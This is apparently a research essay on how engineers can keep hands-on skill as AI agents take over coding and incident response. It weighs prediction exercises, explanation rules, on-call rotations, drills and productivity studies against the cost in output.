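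To use the third level, she should have written down a prediction before she saw any results. The optimizer keeps a running average, v, of the squares of recent gradients (the corrections that the data suggest), and divides each new gradient, g, by its square root:

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g², and the step is proportional to g / √v

If gradients have been around 1 for a while, v is 1 and so is the typical step. Now a gradient of 10 arrives:

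- With β₂ = 0.999, v becomes 0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, and the step is 10 / √1.099 ≈ 9.5.
- With β₂ = 0.95, v becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and the step is 10 / √5.95 ≈ 4.1.

(This leaves out momentum, which smooths the steps in both cases.) The new setting reacts faster, so it takes a much smaller step after a sudden jump. She predicts it will help mainly in runs where the loss spikes, and very little in smooth ones.

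None of the runs has a spike, but the 0.02 gain remains, so either her reasoning is incomplete or something else is helping. She tries several learning rates with each setting, and the gain disappears when the old setting uses a lower rate. The agent had compared the two at a learning rate that suited only the new setting. Neither rerunning nor reimplementing the same comparison would have shown this.

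Predicting exercises a researcher's knowledge of why a method works, and it catches results that are real but have the wrong explanation. It involves no coding, so it can't replace the other levels for someone who wants to keep their programming skills. A failed prediction doesn't prove the agent was wrong, because the researcher may have made the mistake.

Existing rules stay near the first level. Hora and colleagues quote a change to one project's policy that requires "proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work". LLVM gives a pull request with a machine-checked proof as an example of a valuable contribution. Such evidence helps reviewers judge the code but not the person who submitted it. PyTorch wants unread code to be easy to discard and rewrite from scratch, but does not require anyone to rewrite it.

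No AI laboratory appears to have published a rule requiring its researchers to reproduce agents' results at any of these levels, or to have reported the outcomes of such a rule. A laboratory that wanted to try one could ask researchers to write down a prediction before every important result, which takes minutes, and to reimplement only the few claims that other work will depend on.

### Records that could show an effect on skill

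The documents show which rules exist, and the LLVM thread shows what some reviewers noticed. Hora and colleagues leave the question of whether people follow the rules for future work. They cite a study of 385 policies by Chen and colleagues, which found more disclosure and richer review conversations after projects adopted a policy. Richer conversations give contributors more chances to learn, but they don't show what those contributors could do alone afterward.

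Maintainers who compare contributors before and after a new rule may also mistake selection for learning. If the rule only drives away newcomers who can't explain their changes, the share of contributors who can will rise even though nobody has learned anything.

In *Same Project, Different Start*, Ouf and Guizani (2026) used a better design to study a different question. They matched 2,001 people who joined open-source projects through events such as Google Summer of Code with 2,001 who joined on their own, across 330 projects. The event group was more likely to become core contributors (12.1% versus 9.6%) and stayed longer (a median of 8.2 months versus 4.8). Researchers could similarly match newcomers at projects that have explanation rules with newcomers at projects that don't, then compare how many rounds of review their tenth change needs and how often maintainers undo their work. Matching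 would still leave unrecorded differences, such as motivation.

Those records would also reflect assisted performance, because most contributors would still have an agent when they made their tenth change. To measure skill, a project or company would have to add an unassisted test. It could randomly assign half of its newcomers to answer live questions about each of their first five changes and the other half to receive ordinary written review. Three months later, every newcomer would fix a new fault on a call, without AI, in code they had never had to explain.

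## Case reports and field studies: rotation through infrastructure work

In a rotation, researchers and engineers take turns running clusters, data pipelines and deployments, so that several people know how these systems fail. Each turn usually includes on-call duty, which means responding within minutes when monitoring software sends an alert, or "page". Some companies have specialists for this work, called site reliability engineers (SREs).

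The argument for rotation is mostly about incidental learning. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, argues that engineers used to learn which services were fragile and how healthy ones behaved by operating them. In its example, an auto-scaler (software that adds servers when demand rises) starts so many servers that they overwhelm the database, time out before they are ready and try again. The engineers who have to break this loop may not have thought about scaling since the auto-scaler took over. Great Circle offers no measurements and sells advice on the subject, so its essay is more useful for describing the problem than for proving it exists.

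### One outage, handled twice

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk about keeping Anthropic's service running, Palcuie describes an outage that happens quite often. Claude's servers cache intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess a lot of text, and errors appear.

This is easy to misread. Suppose each conversation already has 10,000 tokens (word fragments) and each new message adds 100. The servers process only the 100 new tokens if the conversation is cached, but all 10,100 if it isn't. If 1% of conversations lose their cache, the average is 0.01 × 10,100 + 0.99 × 100 = 200 tokens per message, so the load doubles even though the number of users hasn't changed.

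An engineer working by hand might handle it like this:

1. A page tells her that errors are rising. A graph shows that the load doubled at the same moment.
2. She suspects a rush of users and checks how many messages are arriving. The number is normal.
3. The extra work must come from inside the system, so she checks the cache and finds that servers are missing results they should have.
4. She looks for recent changes and sees that an update is restarting the cache servers.
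5. She stops the update. The cache refills and the errors stop.

Now suppose an agent is paged first. Within a minute it queries every graph and finds that load and errors rose together. It reports that demand has doubled and recommends more servers, and the engineer approves. The update then finishes, the cache refills and the errors stop. The agent writes in its summary that extra servers resolved a traffic spike.

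This engineer read a convincing summary of something that didn't happen. Even a correct summary would have given her no reason to compare incoming messages with internal load or rule out the obvious explanation herself.

The agent's mistake in this example is real. Palcuie says Claude calls this pattern a capacity problem every time, and he has corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions help with this outage, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other outages. He also thinks a new colleague would readily believe Claude's diagnosis. Newer models may do better.

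Another of his stories supports the opposite conclusion. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a burst of server errors. Claude traced them to requests containing exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, and then discovered that roughly 4,000 accounts had been created in the same period, most of them still unused. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and not called the account-abuse team. An engineer can learn a new way to investigate a problem by reading work like this, especially if she knows enough to recognize what is unexpected in it.

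Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it. A rotation could therefore let the agent collect logs and graphs while the person makes the diagnosis. But that wouldn't prepare anyone for an outage that also takes down the agent, and Palcuie's own job includes fixing Claude without being able to use it.

### On-call rotas

Google's *Being On-Call* limits on-call duty to 25% of an SRE's time. If two people are always on call, a team at a single site needs at least 2 / 0.25 = 8 members. With week-long shifts, each member is on call one week in four.

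Google also warns against too little on-call duty. Engineers who are out of touch with live systems can become overconfident or underconfident, and discover what they don't know only during an incident. So Google wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two people on call each week, a 13-week quarter has 26 places, so a rota of more than 26 people can't give everyone a week each quarter. If a hundred researchers shared the duty, each would do about one week a year.

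Palcuie's other reason for keeping the group small is that people who expect the same page again soon will prioritize fixing the cause. If an agent handles the pages, they lose some of that incentive.

Agents also make weeks on call a poor measure of practice. Suppose a system has three incidents a week and eight engineers take turns as the main responder. Each handles about 20 incidents a year. If an agent resolves 90% of them, each engineer handles about two a year while spending the same number of weeks on call.

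The total number of incidents could also rise. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), a report on a discussion hosted by the training company Uptime Labs, notes that the number of incidents depends on how many changes a team makes and how likely each is to fail. If agents triple the number of changes and the failure rate stays the same, each engineer in the example gets about six incidents a year. That is still less than a third of the original 20, and these are the incidents the agent couldn't solve, which makes them a poor starting point for a beginner. A team that uses rotation to preserve skill should count the incidents each person has diagnosed rather than the weeks they were on call.

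### Temporary placement in a reliability team

Google's Mission Control program lets developers spend six months in a site reliability engineering (SRE) team with their manager's permission, according to Container Solutions. In *Adventures in SRE-land*, Newson (2017) describes his placement with the team for Google's cloud computing service. He had a week of general training, then weekly lessons from colleagues, project work and rehearsed incidents. He shadowed people on call, served as the backup and finally became the first responder.

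Newson's first shifts brought four problems, three of them minor. The fourth began when another engineer noticed something odd about a few virtual machines. Newson coordinated the response, checking his plans with a more experienced backup while a developer led the search for the cause. They traced the problem to a change in a release that was still going out, and rolled it back. Their review afterward produced nine follow-up actions.

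People did all of this work in 2017. Palcuie now has Claude list the changes made around the time of an incident, so a developer on the same placement today might have little to do except approve the rollback. The placement would probably still offer more of the practice Newson got at coordinating people than of the practice he got at finding causes.

Palcuie spent his first three months at Anthropic on call for the system that serves Claude. He calls this "a very effective and fast way" to learn it, though stressful. He had already worked in reliability at Google, so he mainly had to learn a new system rather than a new trade. A researcher without that background might learn more slowly or need more help.

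Newcomers can learn on-call work by shadowing in stages. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a first stage in which newcomers receive copies of the on-call engineer's pages without being responsible for them, and the engineer explains the reasoning afterward. On some teams, the newcomer then takes charge while an experienced colleague diagnoses the problem separately, changes nothing and helps if necessary.

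### Rehearsed incidents

Google's best-known rehearsal is the "Wheel of Misfortune", a role-playing game that takes 30 to 60 minutes. A game master prepares a failure, often from a past outage, and picks two people to be on call. They say what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see. Because everything happens in conversation, agents are easy to exclude. But players don't have to find the right graph or type a command, so the game exercises diagnosis more than hands-on skill.

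A second exercise uses real machines. Every quarter, Google's Search reliability team asks participants to predict how a cluster will react to damage, then gradually damages it.

A machine-learning team could do the same with a small training cluster. Suppose the organizer slows down the shared storage. Most participants predict that training will slow down immediately, but the machines have already loaded enough data to keep going for several minutes. The first visible problem is a checkpoint that takes far too long to save. The monitoring software flags the job as frozen and restarts it, and the job must then load its last checkpoint from the same slow storage. Participants who predicted something else have learned that preloaded data can hide a storage problem and that a slow save can trigger a restart. They would probably not have thought to ask an agent about either.

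Google also runs a company-wide disaster exercise each year, but it considers real outages more instructive than hypothetical ones. Bird (2026), in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, is similarly cautious about rehearsals because real incidents don't repeat neatly, and concedes that engineers have nothing as good as a flight simulator. Bird writes for PagerDuty, which sells an agent for handling incidents and so has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

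### Drills with the agents switched off

Great Circle proposes a drill in which the AI tools are down and engineers must investigate a live problem by hand. It also suggests manual deployments at quiet times. InfoQ recommends regular practice through simulations and "game days", on which teams rehearse their response to failures. Bird recommends that teams list which parts of their incident response they could still do without their tools. None of the three describes a team that has held such a drill because agents had taken over its incident response, and none reports results.

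Anthropic's reliability team has kept people on call, mainly because Claude can't yet do the job. Palcuie worries that senior engineers' skills will fade and that junior engineers will miss the easier incidents they used to learn from. He says he hasn't resolved this problem.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues for the opposite of rotation, with agents responding first and paging people only for something new. He is building a product for this, but he has a point about ordinary pages. Many are false alarms, and engineers learn very little from dismissing them, so a team could hand those to an agent and lose almost no useful practice.

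Tane suggests a two-week test in which an agent posts its view of the noisiest alert before any engineer looks at it. The team then counts how often engineers reached a conclusion the agent hadn't. This order favors the agent, because people may adopt its mistakes. InfoQ cites research in which people given incorrect AI recommendations performed significantly worse than they did without AI. If engineers wrote their diagnosis before seeing the agent's, the count would be fairer and they would also get practice.

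If agents keep improving, a well-practiced person might also be unable to fix the failures that agents can't, so drills wouldn't help with the hardest incidents. Drills would still help when the agent itself is down, because the fault could then be an ordinary one.

### What studies of rotation and task variety measured

Research on software work gives some reason to keep people on one system. *Learning from Experience in Software Development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007) examined whether experience makes individuals, groups and organizational units more productive. According to Yao's summary, specialized experience in a system raised individual productivity the most. *A Matter of Balance* (Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan, 2009) studied software maintenance and, according to Yao, found that variety in people's tasks helps only up to a point.

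These findings favor a long placement on one system over short placements on several. People may also need to return to that system later. *Software development management*, which analyzed projects at a Korean IT-services firm, found evidence of forgetting as well as learning.

Rotation's main purpose is to avoid depending on one expert, and measures of individual productivity don't capture that benefit. If only one person could repair a cluster and were unreachable 10% of the time, nobody would be available for 10% of outages. A second person with the same availability would reduce that to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), if their absences were unrelated. A company might accept slightly slower work from both engineers for that protection.

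Studies of rotation itself rely mostly on what people say about it. In *Work Design and Job Rotation in Software Engineering*, Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019) draw on earlier case studies and a literature review to list eight benefits, nine drawbacks and two effects that could be either. The benefits include learning opportunities, a greater variety of skills and more exchange of knowledge, while the drawbacks include conflicts between colleagues and less feedback from others.

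Santos and colleagues then surveyed 126 software professionals at 40 companies, 43% of whom had more than ten years of experience. People who moved more often between teams or projects reported less complex work, less feedback from the work itself, less satisfaction and more burnout. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that rotation caused any of this. Companies may move people more often when their jobs are simpler.

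Feedback on whether a repair lasted still matters for learning. An engineer who repairs a data pipeline in the last week of her placement and then returns to research may never hear that the same fault came back a month later. She could keep attending reviews of incidents she handled, which would give her that feedback without extending the placement.

These studies all predate coding agents. Santos and colleagues measured perceptions of work, and the two productivity studies measured output, so none of these studies can show whether rotation preserves unassisted skill when the people rotating have an agent to do the work.

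### Newcomers who delegate the work

A newcomer can complete a rotation while the agent does nearly all the reasoning. Palcuie describes a teammate of two or three months, not yet trained for on-call duty, who pointed Claude at the logs during a series of crashes. Claude found the file, line and error message before Palcuie had finished two pages of logs. The quick diagnosis was excellent for the service, and the teammate may have learned something from it, but they could have done the same on any system without knowing how it worked. The Anthropic engineer who gave Claude a cluster full of crashing training jobs also had a real infrastructure problem to learn from, but Claude did the testing.

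Google's reversed shadowing could help if an agent took the experienced colleague's place. The agent would investigate each page immediately but hide its conclusion until the newcomer had written down a diagnosis and the evidence for it. The newcomer would then compare the two, and an experienced engineer would review any disagreement, because the agent might be wrong. The team could limit this to pages where a ten-minute delay harms nobody. During a serious outage, everyone should use the agent immediately, and the newcomer can practice on the saved logs later.

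## What the practices cost in time and output

Working for an hour without an agent reduces output by whatever the agent would have added, so the loss depends on how much faster agents make people. Estimates of that speedup differ widely, partly because the tools keep improving and partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of coding assistants, covers studies that measured "productivity" as the time a task took, the number of changes in a repository or developers' own impressions.

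### How much faster people work with AI

Several early experiments found moderate productivity gains from AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers in total found that AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026).

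METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

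METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, but both margins of error include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data, which lack those withheld tasks, and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

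Field data from one company show a larger gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) covers 802 developers at a software company that placed no limit on their use of AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Comparing developers with their own earlier output and removing company-wide changes gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in newer repositories but only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

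Self-reported gains are higher and less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ when, for example, a researcher spends an hour building a dashboard that she would never have considered worth a week. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from only two and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The 50% productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 deserves similar caution.

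### The price of an unassisted hour

Suppose an engineer produces 1 unit of work an hour alone and *s* units with AI. If she spends a share *p* of her hours without AI, her average hour yields (1 − p) × s + p units instead of s. The share of output she loses is therefore:

(s − (1 − p)s − p) / s = p(1 − 1/s)

The term 1 − 1/s is the share of time that AI saves on a task, so her loss is that share multiplied by the share of her hours she works unassisted. If she worked a tenth of her hours unassisted, she would lose 3.2% of her output at He and colleagues' cautious estimate and 5.2% at the raw figure of 2.09. At the speeds METR measured in early 2025, she would have gained 1.9%.

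The loss can never exceed p, however fast agents become, because an hour's practice can't cost more than the hour. But that applies only if she budgets her practice in hours. If she promises to do one task in ten by hand, she has to finish each of those tasks however long it takes. The same 10% can then become very expensive, as these illustrative figures show:

| Speed with AI (s) | Output lost if a tenth of hours are unassisted | Output lost if a tenth of tasks are unassisted |
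|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 times | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 times | 9.0% | 47.4% |

(The last column uses 1 − 1/(0.9 + 0.1s) because each unassisted task takes s times as long.) One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Under a sensible rule, he would work alone for an hour or two, write down his findings and then hand the rest to an agent.

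The formula assumes that agents are idle during the unassisted hour and that AI speeds up all work equally. The loss is smaller if an agent can continue a long job in the background, or if the engineer chooses a task where AI helps little. But such a task would be a poor choice if she wants to keep a skill the agent has taken over, because AI probably saves the most time on work that uses that skill.

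The formula also counts unassisted work as useful output. If she practices on a failure that an agent has already solved, she produces nothing new and loses the full p. One such hour in a 40-hour week reduces her output by 2.5%, however much faster AI makes her. If AI makes her three times as fast, an hour spent on a real bug without AI would reduce her output by 1.7%, but somebody would have to wait longer for the fix.

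Her employer would spend a little less on the agent. At the company described by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, so using it 10% less would save about $86 per developer a month.

### Checks on every change

Checking every change takes more time as agents produce more changes. The developers in the study by He and colleagues worked on code about 15 days a month and opened about three pull requests on each of those days. Spending five minutes explaining each one would take about 15 minutes a day.

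An engineer who runs several agents might instead submit 20 small changes a day. At five minutes each, the checks would take 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Fitting them into the same day would raise the time per change from 24 minutes to 29 and cut her output by 17%. If better agents let her make 60 changes a day without checks, each would take 8 minutes, or 13 with the check, and the loss would grow to 38%. This loss can approach 100% as agents get faster, unlike the loss from unassisted hours.

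These figures are also illustrative, and they include the full five minutes as extra work. Somebody should read the change anyway, so a good explanation may replace part of an ordinary review. In the gate trial, explaining code took a median of 14.2 minutes in sessions that averaged about an hour.

As with oral defences, a team can limit the time this takes by picking changes at random. One a day takes five minutes whether the agent made three changes or sixty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would pick an experiment or a major change and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. If a quarter of such contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure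 (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Seventeen audits with three contributors each would take about 77 hours of staff time. In a department of 100 people, that is roughly 0.15% of a quarter's working hours. The estimate leaves out the auditors' preparation, which could be considerable because they must first learn the systems. It also leaves out the largest loss, the pause in development after a failed audit, which would last until the team could show that it understood its work.

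No laboratory has yet piloted the proposal. The audits would give each person little practice, only about one meeting every six months in this example. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people study their work more carefully, which would help reduce comprehension debt more than it would help preserve hands-on skill.

### Learning modes and rotation

The time a learning mode takes depends on when people use it. If Claude Code's Learning style stops five times a day and the user takes ten minutes to write each missing piece, the user spends 50 minutes on code that the agent could have written almost immediately. People who delegate more work spend more time this way, because more features contain more design decisions. A developer who turns the mode on just for her first week with a new library spends the extra time only during that week. Optional lessons like SHIELD's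 take no time when people ignore them.

When a researcher rotates onto an infrastructure team for months, her employer loses much less output than her research team does, because she does useful work in the meantime. Suppose she stays for six months, doing half as much as a specialist for the first three months and as much as one after that. The employer loses 1.5 months of her output, or about 4% if she rotates once every three years. The time her colleagues spend teaching her would add to that loss, as would any research that only she could have done.

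### What people and companies have shown they will pay

METR unintentionally tested how much developers dislike working without AI when it paid them $50 an hour and asked them to do about half of their submitted tasks without it. Some refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the no-AI tasks. METR had paid $150 an hour in the original study, so the lower rate probably explains some of the reluctance.

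The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, because it had to estimate the salaries and the answers varied enormously. Both findings also concern far more unassisted work than an hour a week. An engineer who picks her own hour can choose one when she needs the agent least, and many developers already avoid AI for some of their work.

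At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as agents wrote more code. The company relied mostly on automated review rather than slowing the flow of changes or setting aside more time to read them, and the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A company that makes this choice is unlikely to adopt a rule that adds five minutes of explanation to every change.

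Google's six-month placements, which predate coding agents, show that a large employer will sometimes pay for months of learning, though Google got months of work in return. The product documents for learning modes don't include usage figures. People in the gate trial couldn't switch the gate off, even if it annoyed them, so the trial can't show how many would have left it on.

### Mandates and token leaderboards

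Many employers, however, now press their staff to use AI. He and colleagues note that Shopify's chief executive called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. They also cite research by Miller and colleagues finding that when a company raises its targets without giving people time to build skill with AI, the pressure can undermine the gains the company wanted.

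Some companies count the tokens their employees use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an employee-built leaderboard of Meta's 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, but Meta also has an official dashboard for software engineers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Munis describes several targets for using AI but none for working without it.

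Counting what people do can pressure them even if the count has no official consequences. Amazon told employees that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but according to Fortune (2026), several believed that managers watched it anyway. LeadDev reports that Amazon later retired its usage leaderboard after employees began using AI to improve their ranking. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer (*The Pulse*) that he inflated his token use because he didn't want to be seen using too few tokens.

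Token counts exaggerate the cost of unassisted work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared token use with commits (saved changes to code) for 404 engineers at JetBrains over five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, she made only about 10% more commits. If the same relationship holds for small reductions, an engineer who stopped using AI for a tenth of her time could score 10% lower on a token leaderboard but make only about 1.4% fewer commits. The study found only an association, however, and commits leave out the analysis and planning for which many engineers also used agents.

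Programmers whose employers require AI or consider its use in performance reviews have complained of losing skill, according to interviews by the news site 404 Media that Sims relays in *Forced to vibe code at work, programmers say their skills are deteriorating*. Sims writes that many developers who are free to choose are returning to writing code by hand. People with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the interviews don't show how common the problem is.

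A company that wants people to practice would at least have to exempt practice time from its usage targets and allow for it in its deadlines.

### Who pays and who gains

When an engineer practices during working hours, her employer gets less output but still pays her full salary. She also keeps the skill when she leaves. The employer can therefore lose money on practice that is worthwhile overall.

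Suppose an hour a week of hands-on work on real bugs reduces an engineer's AI-assisted output by 33 hours in a year, which is what the formula gives for 50 weeks at three times the speed. Suppose it also adds the equivalent of 40 hours to her output the following year, for a net gain of 7 hours. If there is a 30% chance that she will have left by then, her employer can expect only 28 hours back and is better off refusing. If she does leave, the gain goes to her next employer, or to her if she can negotiate higher pay.

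The problem is worst for junior engineers, who need the most practice. Companies would rather hire experienced people trained elsewhere, but if they all do this, there will be fewer experienced people to hire.

Employers have more reason to pay for knowledge that is useful mainly to them, such as how the company's training cluster fails or how its code works, because engineers who leave take less of that value with them. This gives employers more reason to pay for rotation and explanation rules than for general programming exercises, which engineers may have to do in their own time. People with children or a second job have less free time, so leaving practice to individuals also affects who stays skilled.

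Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may weaken comprehension audits to keep up with rivals, and think a mandate covering all laboratories would be the strongest remedy. Under a shared rule, no laboratory could gain an advantage by skipping the audits. Engineers could still take their skills elsewhere, but each laboratory would also be hiring people the others had paid to train.

### The case for paying nothing

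Skipping these practices makes sense if people can direct agents well without being able to code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides the best evidence for this. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, counting only successes backed by firm evidence such as passing tests. Knowledge of the subject mattered more, with people who seemed to be novices at the task succeeding in 15% of all sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

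Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and its own model judged both success and expertise from session transcripts, which can't show whether the code still worked a month later. These limits weaken the case for spending a staff training budget on the subject matter and letting agents code, though an employer could reasonably draw that conclusion from the results. For an engineer who keeps model training runs going, the subject matter also includes how those runs fail, and she learns much of that by repairing them. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success in 15% of them, compared with only 4% for novices.

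Even if hands-on skill remains valuable, not everyone needs it. Suppose all ten engineers on a team practice for an hour a week. By the estimate above, they give up about 333 hours of output a year in total. Suppose also that practiced engineers would shorten an outage that agents can't fix by five hours, and that each hour of outage is as bad as losing 30 hours of output. Practice then saves the equivalent of 150 hours of output per outage, so the team needs more than two such outages a year to make up for the output it gives up.

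If only two of the ten practice, the time spent falls to 67 hours, and one such outage every two years is enough to justify it, provided that one of the two is reachable when it happens. The calculation leaves out any benefit to their everyday supervision of agents. An employer that expects little of that benefit and less frequent outages would do better to have no one practice.
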